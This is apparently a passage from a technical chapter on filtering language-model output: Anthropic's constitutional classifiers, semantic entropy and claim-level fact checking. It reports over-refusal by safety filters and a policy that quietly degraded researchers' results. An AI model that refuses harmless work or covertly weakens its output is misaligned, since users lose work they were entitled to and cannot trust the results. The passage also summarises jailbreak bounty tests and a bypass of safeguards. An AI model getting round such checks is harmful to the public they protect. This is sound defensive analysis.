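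Google also used selection to create training examples for Gemini, Bard's successor. In a passage of the Gemini technical report reposted by HackerNoon, Google describes how a language model revised replies to harmful requests, guided by the company's content policy, and chose among several candidates. Users no longer have to wait for this selection because it happens before training.

Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, describes a process for selecting replies at answering time that is very close to LaMDA's. The model drafts several versions of a reply with the help of search, a safety check removes those that violate policy, and the app shows the highest-ranked of the rest. Google calls the safety check a "double-check" because training should already have made such violations rare. Other developers have since built much more elaborate classifiers for safety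 checks, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers.

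## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers: filtering harmful text in stages

LaMDA's safety filter compared one score for all kinds of harm with one threshold. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are narrower and target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They designed it to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, because someone building a weapon would need answers to many questions.

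### Rules, examples and two classifiers

The "constitution" is a written list of the kinds of content the system should permit and forbid. For example, the chemical-weapons version permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list matters as much as the forbidden one because it teaches the classifiers which related topics are harmless.

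A language model without safety training then writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Other automatic steps translate and reword these examples and add simulated attacks. The team also mixes in harmless text collected from contractors. To change the policy, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples, whereas LaMDA's team would have needed new human ratings. However, artificial examples may differ from the text the filter receives in use, as Facebook's weather filters showed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who built the successor, suggest in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that data closer to real traffic could improve the classifiers.

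The 2025 system uses two classifiers trained on these examples. One reads the request before the model answers, and the other reads the answer. Both are language models, and either can block the exchange.

### Stopping an answer partway

Chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waited for the end would make users wait too. The answer classifier instead makes a new estimate after every token. Each estimate, *p*ₜ, is the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the text so far. The system stops the answer as soon as one estimate exceeds the threshold *θ*, so it cuts off any answer for which

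$$\max_t p_t > \theta.$$

Later harmless text cannot offset a single high estimate, and a long answer has more chances to produce one by accident. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging scores over neighboring tokens, which makes one odd word less likely to stop an answer.

Two answers can share a harmless opening when only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. The training labels apply to whole answers, so ordinary training would push the classifier's estimated probability of harm for the shared opening toward 50%. Anthropic's training method gives the most weight to the points where the classifier is most confident of harm, which lets the opening keep a low score.

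Displaying text immediately also rules out ranking, since a ranker needs several complete candidates before the user sees any. A system that generates candidates without displaying them can still use this kind of filter to stop bad ones early, which saves computation.

For the filter to work, the rest of the software has to act on its decision. During Anthropic's tests, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One participant's report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found the error.

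### What the 2025 version blocked

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering outsiders up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of them reported a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype was unusable because it also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

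The team then lengthened the permitted list, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. In an automated test on chemical weapons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

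The 14% figure comes from a test that contained only attacks that had succeeded against a model without safety training. Because the test left out the easy cases, the figure does not mean that Claude answered most harmful requests. The 0.38-point figure applies only to the chemical-weapons list. The improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic when Sharma and colleagues applied it to the prototype's broader list, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

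### A cheap check before a costly one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the usual solution to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a first check that used little computation dismissed most of the image and left the ambiguous parts to more intensive checks. Cunningham and colleagues did the same with conversations, using a lightweight classifier to check every exchange and a more accurate one to check only those the first flags.

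If the two checks cost *c*₁ and *c*₂ per exchange, and the first flags 5% of exchanges, the average cost is

$$c_1 + 0.05\,c_2.$$

Suppose the second check uses 100 units of compute and 5% of exchanges reach it. If the first check uses 10 units, the average is 15 units per exchange. If the first check uses 33, the average is 38, and most of that comes from the first check. Once few exchanges reach the second stage, the way to save more is to reduce the compute the first stage uses.

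The first staged version had this problem. Its first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and flagged about 10% of traffic, so the average was 0.43*c*₂, with 77% of that from the first stage. The team then replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers the model already produces as it writes. In the paper's example, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. This makes *c*₁ almost zero, and the probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the average falls to about 0.055*c*₂. That is about an eighth of the earlier average, in line with the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

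The successor also judges each answer together with its request, because an answer such as "Yes, for about two hours" could be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. The first version of this combined classifier needed 50% more computation than the pair it replaced. The table compares the versions and counts an attack as a serious failure if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

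| Version | Relative cost | Serious failures found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The savings in compute are large, but not all of them come from staging. A newer, more efficient second classifier alone cut compute use to a third.

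The evidence on security is weaker because there were few failures. At the oldest version's failure rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced only about four failures, so the two observed could be luck. The three newer versions together had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, which is less than half the old rate. But the versions guarded different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and payments over time. Expert testers outside the payment program also found universal jailbreaks for the first two-stage version, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

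Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025. But their own rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the new design probably accounts for only a small part of the difference.

### How the errors of two stages combine

In the staged design, the second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags, and the system blocks only those that both flag. A harmful exchange therefore gets through if either stage misses it. If the first stage misses 2% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 5% of those it receives, the system stops 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%, of them. Even a perfect second stage could not raise this above 98%, because the first stage would still miss 2%.

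The second stage reduces wrong refusals. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those, the system refuses 0.05% of harmless exchanges.

In the 2025 design, by contrast, either classifier could block an exchange. With the same error rates, and assuming the two classifiers make mistakes independently, this design would miss only 0.1% of harmful exchanges but refuse about 6% of harmless ones. On a sample of attacks from the prototype's test, the request classifier reduced the success rate from about 14% to 2%, and adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

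A first stage should therefore err toward flagging too much. The probe flagged harmless science questions more often than the separate classifiers did. That would be a serious fault if the probe made the final decision, but in a first stage it mostly adds some computation. In a month of real traffic, the whole system would have refused 0.05% of exchanges, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 that the probe sent on.

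The final decision combines both scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45. On a set of recorded attacks, a probe combined with a classifier did better than two separate classifiers, apparently because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with those of the classifiers. Tan and colleagues found a similar benefit from adding a second model to their error detector.

### Missed harm and refused work

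Stricter thresholds catch more harmful text but also increase over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on over-refusal. One limit allowed the system to refuse at most an extra 0.5% of harmless requests in a public collection of longer chatbot conversations.

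The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, as in Kalai and colleagues' rule for abstaining. If letting harmful text through is 999 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the system should block anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Most of what it blocks may then be harmless. A more capable model can do more damage, which lowers the threshold further. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both.

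When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose a low threshold for its safeguards, which also cover cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and says that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The system passes a flagged request to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it. Like the weather assistant's template, this fallback reduces the harm of a wrong rejection.

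Some users still complained that harmless requests stopped their sessions in the middle of a task. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the filters at first caught almost all biology questions. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, describes a separate policy that quietly hampered researchers using Fable 5 to build competing models. It drew enough criticism that Anthropic reversed it within days of the launch. A hidden restriction can do more damage than an open refusal, because the user may trust the weakened result.

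Anthropic defended the strict biology filter by arguing that Fable 5 outperformed experts on some biology tasks and could significantly help someone making a biological weapon. It also argued that dangerous and useful biology overlap. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

In August the company nevertheless loosened the filter by rewriting the classifier's constitution, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results now get through far more often, while virology and toxicology remain restricted. The drop suggests that Anthropic considered most of the earlier fallbacks unnecessary. Determining whether the filter became more accurate or only more permissive would require comparing how much harmful content it caught before and after the change.

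In June, someone also found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned by 1 July with a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block techniques nobody has tried yet.

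### The release pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause lasts until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harm, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026).

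Amodei also announced that the company would start training its next model in January, at least six weeks late. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that this separate measure does not affect the models already on sale.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the danger of misuse depends on the safeguards developers build and how they test them. In June, Anthropic accepted more wrong refusals in order to release a stronger model. By November, it was holding new models back until its filters became more accurate.

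### Harmless falsehoods

These filters screen for harm, so they let harmless falsehoods through. An invented birthday, for example, matches nothing on the list of forbidden content, so neither stage is designed to block it. But a filter of this kind could block instructions that look dangerous and would never work.

An answer's accuracy affects how dangerous it is. Sharma and colleagues point out that novices can't check scientific claims, so a model gives them substantial help only if it is reliably accurate. Yet their tests measured harm by comparing an answer's details with those that often appeared in an unguarded model's answers. An error that the unguarded model made consistently could therefore count as harmful information.

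Catching an invented birthday requires a different signal, such as whether the model gives the same date when asked again. Checking this requires no outside source.

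## Semantic entropy: using disagreement between samples as a filter

When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, the disagreement alone was a sign that the answers were unreliable. Farquhar and colleagues measure such disagreement with semantic entropy, a score of how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. A system can use it as a filter by withholding an answer when the score is too high. The method needs no labeled examples of true and false answers.

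### Computing the score

The program samples several answers to the question, ten in the main experiments, changing only the random seed. It then groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that if either is true, the other must be true as well. The test has to run in both directions because a specific answer, such as "born on 3 July", entails a vaguer one, such as "born in July", but not the reverse.

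A language model judges entailment between answers, and its prompt includes the question because an answer like "Paris" asserts nothing by itself. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". To save computation, the program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

The last step is to compute the entropy over the groups. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is

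$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Suppose ten answers split into groups of 5, 3 and 2. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. A split of 9 and 1 gives about 0.33. The entropy can range from 0, when all ten answers agree, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when no two do. With a threshold of 0.6, the system would decline the question with the 5–3–2 split and answer the one with the 9–1 split.

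Counting answers this way requires only the model's text. If the model's probabilities are also available, the program can instead add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals to sum to 1. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

Like the two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tried, semantic entropy scores the question rather than each candidate, so the system either accepts the question or abstains. When it abstains on the 5–3–2 split, it discards all three groups, even if the group of five is correct. When it accepts a question, it must still pick an answer. Farquhar and colleagues generated one more answer at a temperature of 0.1, which favors the model's most likely answer, and judged the system on that additional answer.

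### Why wording misleads

Entropy measures uncertainty, and the simplest way to apply it to a language model is to compute it over the exact text of its answers. This can overstate uncertainty, because a model can be confident of a fact and still phrase it in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". If ten answers name Paris in ten different wordings, their entropy is 2.30, the same as if they had named ten different cities. Grouping the answers by meaning first reduces the entropy to 0 for the ten wordings and leaves it at 2.30 for the ten cities.

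In the experiments, when asked which sector of construction covers refineries and mills, Llama 2 70B phrased the same answer, the industrial sector, in several ways. Ordinary entropy wrongly marked this as a confabulation, but semantic entropy did not. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, the model described a different function each time, and both measures correctly marked the answer as a confabulation.

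The grouping step can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The strict test put these in separate groups, so the system would have rejected a correct answer. Grouping answers that differ in meaning can also hide a real disagreement. In a blog post about the method, Farquhar and colleagues describe how the program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. They recommend that developers check the groupings on examples from their own application.

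### Long passages

A biography contains many claims, so two versions rarely entail each other even if both are true. Regenerating each sentence doesn't help, because the model may write about the person's family one time and their career the next. Farquhar and colleagues therefore broke the passage into separate claims and tested each one by asking questions about it.

The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. A language model split the biographies into 150 claims, which the researchers checked by hand, finding 45 wrong. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, such as "Where was she born?" for a claim that someone was born in Leeds. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. The researchers computed the entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, and averaged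 the results over the six questions. If more than half of the answers to a question were refusals such as "unknown", they assigned that question the maximum entropy.

This procedure predicted errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Its mistakes came mainly from questions that missed the point of the claim. It also takes a lot of computation. Checking one biography, which contained about seven claims, required generating the questions and roughly 130 extra answers. Because each claim gets its own score, a system can remove one doubtful date and keep the rest of the biography.

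### The results of 2024

The main experiments used short answers. Farquhar and colleagues tested six Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. They withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, so the models had to answer from memory and made more mistakes. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer to decide whether it was correct.

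The researchers, like Tan and colleagues, scored each method by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two wrong answers have entropies of 1.03 and 0.33, and two right ones have 0.50 and 0. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but a developer can't use it to work out how many right answers a particular threshold would discard.

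Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. Showing the model its own sampled answers and asking whether its main answer was true scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's activations scored 0.687, and did worse on question sets it wasn't trained on. Semantic entropy avoids that problem because it needs no training.

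These scores count every wrong answer, including errors the model makes consistently, which the method cannot detect. The AUROC for confabulations alone should therefore be higher. Farquhar and colleagues also took the result as evidence that confabulations made up a large share of these models' errors. They estimated that the method takes about ten times as much computation as simply answering the question.

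### Comparisons from 2026

Semantic entropy did much worse in a large comparison two years later. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets that included summaries, computer code and long calculations as well as short questions. The table lists five detectors, with the average AUROC of each for four models and the time each needed to process 100 examples with the smallest model.

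| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Seconds per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 444 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 441 |
| Perplexity | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 4.5 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| MIND | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 84 |

SelfCheckGPT also relies on consistency, but it tests whether samples contradict the main answer. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's wording is under the model, so it needs only one answer. SAPLMA and MIND are small classifiers that take the model's activations as input, like the probe in Anthropic's safety filter, but Li and colleagues trained them to predict whether an answer is false. They also need only one answer, which accounts for most of the difference in time.

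The wider range of tasks explains part of the drop for semantic entropy. It scored between 0.71 and 0.79 on trivia questions, but between 0.50 and 0.55 on a set of school mathematics problems. In 2024, the models answered mathematics problems in one brief sentence, but in the newer test they wrote out their working, and two correct solutions with different steps may not entail each other. Li and colleagues also used a different model to judge entailment and took five samples instead of ten.

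The comparison favors the classifiers because they trained on 60% of each dataset and were tested on questions from the same dataset. For trivia, that was roughly 5,900 training examples, while the classifier that lost to semantic entropy in 2024 had 400. The amount of training data seems to matter. In the timing runs, which used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, SAPLMA averaged 0.58 and semantic entropy 0.64. With the full training data, SAPLMA averaged 0.72 and semantic entropy 0.58 on the same datasets. The scores from the timing runs are rough because each run had about 20 test examples.

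However, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that semantic entropy was the best single method on short factual questions about trivia and life science, although every method did much worse on a set of medical questions. The paper also tests a compromise, a classifier trained to predict semantic entropy from the activations for one answer, which avoids repeated sampling after training.

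Some of the highest scores for activation classifiers probably reflect flaws in the test data. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.997 on questions from the HaluEval dataset, where methods based on sampling did no better than chance. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, scored 0.98 on HaluEval by comparing the wording of its ready-made right and wrong answers, without using a model's activations. A classifier could therefore score well by learning differences in wording.

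Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detectors on models' free-form answers and found that the results depended on the dataset. On HaluBench, two classifiers trained on labeled answers scored about 0.91, while methods that used no labels, including a version of MIND, scored near chance. MIND's good results in the table may therefore be largely due to the labels that Li and colleagues gave it. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents, every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

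Li and colleagues got 0.70 to 0.78 with SAPLMA on RAGTruth. They generated new answers and labeled them with GPT-4o-mini, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu used labels from human experts. It is unclear which result better predicts performance in use. Both comparisons used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so they do not show how well these detectors work on the leading models of 2026.

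A developer with access to a model's activations and several thousand labeled answers from the intended application should probably train a classifier. Semantic entropy is more useful when there are no labels, or when the model is available only through a service that returns text.

### Errors the model repeats

Semantic entropy can't detect a false answer that the model gives every time. If a model is asked what drinking Red Bull gives you and answers "wings" in all ten samples, the entropy is zero, so the answer passes even the strictest threshold, which accepts only unanimous answers.

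Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee that an answer is factual. They think low semantic entropy gives moderate confidence only that the model has not made a careless error.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the samples were wrong on nearly half of the questions on which they all agreed. On the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues collected, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 across four models and two datasets. Scores near or below chance are almost inevitable because these errors have an entropy of about zero, and no right answer can have lower entropy. Classifiers that use activations scored between 0.69 and 0.79 on the same kind of error, even when their training questions came from the other dataset.

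The results are similar for popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers that use activations. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for correct answers, so the samples agreed almost completely in both cases.

Newer models may repeat errors more often because they write out their reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else about the model. Each model answered every problem eight times. On 500 mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched was higher with reasoning on, rising from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger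 one. It rose in all ten combinations of model and dataset.

Reasoning also made the models right more often, so the sets of problems they failed on differed between the two modes. To allow for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. Wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning in all nine combinations that had enough problems. The models made fewer errors with reasoning, but disagreement between samples was less useful for detecting the errors that remained.

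Comparing the answer with other models' answers can catch some of these errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) looked at the 5% of answers on which a model disagreed with itself least. Within that group, wrong answers conflicted with other models' answers significantly more than right ones did. Earlier systems had consulted other models only when the first model's own samples disagreed, so they would miss these errors. The comparison still fails if all the models have learned the same misconception.

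### Questions with several right answers

Entropy can also be high when the model isn't confabulating. Suppose a user asks for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, and a model answers "Royalists" five times and "Parliamentarians" five times. The entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, so a filter with a threshold of 0.6 would reject the question even though all ten answers are correct.

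*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured this effect with 539 questions, each rewritten in several versions, including one with a single right answer and one that accepted any of several. The paper scored detectors by how much accuracy improved when a system rejected the most uncertain answers. A score of 0 means the detector did no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 means it rejected every wrong answer before any right one. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one right answer and 0.429 on those with several. All 16 detectors tested did worse on questions with several right answers.

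A question can also have several answers because it is ambiguous. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", which could refer to an anagram or to dyslexia. Another example is a question about the most common rock in the Earth's crust, which is granite under the continents and mafic rock under the oceans. They found that error rates rose with semantic entropy on clear questions but varied much less with it on ambiguous ones. They also cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues that consistency-based scores are guaranteed to track a model's lack of knowledge only if the question itself leaves no uncertainty about the answer.

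Ambiguity does not always raise the entropy. *Why Don't You Know?* included a third version of each question, with key details removed so that nobody could answer without asking for clarification. Uncertainty scores tended to be too low on these questions, which suggests that the models often settled on one reading.

The right response depends on why the samples disagree. If the model lacks the knowledge, the system should abstain or search for the answer. If several answers are valid, it can return any of them. If the question is ambiguous, it should ask the user what they meant. Semantic entropy is a single number that doesn't distinguish these cases, and Farquhar and colleagues did not try to separate them.

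Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict whether a question is ambiguous. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy predicted ambiguity barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 on a set of ambiguous questions, while the model's activations reached 0.71 to 0.73. Adding information about ambiguity improved error prediction for all six uncertainty measures they tested, including semantic entropy.

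## Answers on cardiology guidelines: checking and rewriting claim by claim

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats consistently, but comparing the answer with a trusted document, such as a clinical guideline for medical questions, can reveal them. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested a system that splits an answer into single claims, checks each one against guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC), and rewrites those that fail. LaMDA's search step also corrected drafts, but this system records a verdict, a passage and a reason for each claim so that people can review its decisions.

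### The five stages

The test used 160 questions on four ESC guidelines from 2021 to 2025. One hundred questions describe a patient, and 60 ask for specific facts. A practising internist reviewed and approved them all.

In the first stage, GPT-5.4 answers from memory in six or seven sentences. It receives no guideline text, because the researchers wanted to study errors that occur naturally. The prompt asks for specific thresholds and forbids hedging, since the verifier can miss errors in vague wording. It can check an exact cut-off against the guideline, but a sentence like "Surgery may be reasonable in some patients" contradicts almost nothing. The prompt also discourages the model from saying when it doesn't know a threshold, so the model probably guesses more often than under an ordinary prompt.

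GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, then splits the answer into claims that each state one fact. It labels each claim as a general guideline statement or a statement about the patient, which no guideline could confirm. In the third stage, a search program retrieves the five guideline passages most similar to each general claim. In the fourth stage, GPT-4.1-mini labels each of these claims as supported, refuted or unverifiable, using only the retrieved passages.

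In the last stage, GPT-5.4 rewrites the answer to fix the refuted claims, and the system splits the new version into claims and checks them. It repeats this up to three times, stopping early if the verifier refutes nothing. Unverifiable claims stay in the answer, so an invented statement can remain if the five passages don't cover its subject.

The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran every question three times with each. This produced 1,920 final answers, which cost less than two cents each.

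### What the verifier refuted

On the first pass, the verifier refuted 606 claim instances. An instance is one occurrence of a claim in one run with one search method, so the same error can count several times. Masimov and colleagues reviewed all 606 by hand, and the internist confirmed those they labeled true hallucinations.

| Finding | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination, contradicting the guideline | 284 | 47% |
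| Verifier error, where the claim agreed with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| Taken from a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

A developer who counted every refutation as a hallucination would have reported about twice as many as there were.

The 284 instances came from only 59 distinct claims, and most were small errors. Twenty-five gave a wrong numerical threshold. Another 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by stating that a treatment "is recommended" when the guideline says only that doctors should consider it.

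With each search method, more than half of the hallucinations the verifier found were flagged in only one of the three runs. Masimov and colleagues interpret this as unstable detection and suggest running the system three times. However, each run apparently started from a new answer, so many of these errors may have been absent from the other two answers. They would then be confabulations in the strict sense, and flagging one in the first answer would not help correct the second.

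The search method modestly affected precision, the share of refuted claims that were actually hallucinations. Precision was 44.7% with long passages drawn from all four guidelines and 50.6% with short passages from only the relevant sections. The researchers knew which sections were relevant because they had written each question from them, but a real system would often have to guess.

### Errors in the final answers

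After the last round, the answers still contained 76 refuted claims, of which 49 were errors and 27 were correct claims that had been wrongly refuted. The errors appeared in 32 of the 1,920 answers, or 1.7%. Counted by claim, hallucinations fell from 284 to 49, a drop of about 83%. The paper reports a reduction of roughly an order of magnitude, but it compares 284 claim instances with 32 answers, each of which can contain several errors.

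Both final figures count only claims that the verifier still refuted at the end. To estimate how many errors it had missed, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. One gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. After adjusting for how the sample was chosen, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. Each answer had about seven accepted claims, so if errors occur independently, roughly one answer in five contains an undetected error, with an interval of 5% to 40%. The 1.7% figure therefore does not reliably indicate how often a doctor would receive a wrong answer.

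Rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 remaining errors (35%). Another 26 were hallucinations it failed to fix, and the other six were version mismatches or new errors.

Most of the damage from rewriting began when the verifier refuted a correct claim. Rewriting fixed 38 of the 59 distinct hallucinations, but of the 75 distinct claims that the verifier had wrongly refuted, it turned 15 into errors and weakened another 17. When GPT-5.4 is told to fix a correct claim, it can only follow the instruction by changing something that was right. A wrong rejection can therefore create a false claim, whereas in an ordinary filter it only removes a sound candidate.

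Rewriting can also weaken claims. This problem is less obvious, because a vaguer answer can pass the check while telling the doctor less. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluations report how much supported content remains after revision, as well as how many claims become supported.

### When revision helps

Other studies find that revision makes some correct answers wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes a case in which revision raised overall accuracy by more than 20 percentage points but made 19.1% of the correct answers wrong. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a model that checked its own work corrected 10.8% of its wrong answers and changed 3.9% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if more than about 27%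 of the original answers are wrong. The model also became worse at recognizing correct answers over repeated rounds, which is a reason to limit the number of rounds.

A similar system for cancer guidelines did better. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, used GPT-4o at every stage and let it consult the guidelines before answering. On 40 real cases from a tumor board, a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment, the process improved half of the answers and made 7.5% worse. On 60 simpler questions, it improved 10% of the answers and made none worse. It used about ten times as many tokens as just answering the question.

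The verifier used by Vladika and colleagues had a precision of 66% to 100% across four sets of questions, well above the cardiology figures. Its recall, the share of wrong claims it caught, was 46% to 78%. Giving it four worked examples had raised recall from 44% to 78% but lowered precision from 95% to 61%. Vladika and colleagues accepted the lower precision because the rewriting stage could dismiss false alarms. In the cardiology system, the rewriting stage did this too rarely to rely on, since only 30 of the 75 wrongly refuted claims clearly ended up correct and at full strength.

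All 32 of the cardiology system's known bad answers still contained a claim that the verifier had refuted, so the system could have avoided them by abstaining whenever such a claim remained. It would have withheld only 1.2% to 3.8% of its final answers, depending on the search method. *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a step like this, which finds symptoms of colorectal cancer in clinical notes. It checks and revises each finding for up to five rounds, then refers unresolved ones to a person. Only 1.5% of 4,033 findings were referred. Revision corrected 98 findings and introduced errors into 35, raising precision from 76% to 85% with almost no change in recall.

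### Good ranking, poor threshold

A verifier can rank claims well by how doubtful they are and still raise mostly false alarms. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) found this in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents in which human annotators had marked the unsupported passages. The verifier, Qwen-2.5-32B, scored each claim from 0 to 1 for how well the document supported it, and the system flagged any claim that scored below 0.5.

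The verifier's AUROC was 0.881, so it gave an unsupported claim a lower score than a supported one in about 88% of pairs. But the annotators judged only 40.1% of the claims it flagged to be unsupported. The table shows how the results changed with the threshold.

| Flag claims scoring below | Claims flagged | Actually unsupported | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,050 | 952 | 0.464 | 0.789 |
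| 0.50 | 2,584 | 1,035 | 0.401 | 0.858 |
| 0.90 | 3,315 | 1,098 | 0.331 | 0.910 |

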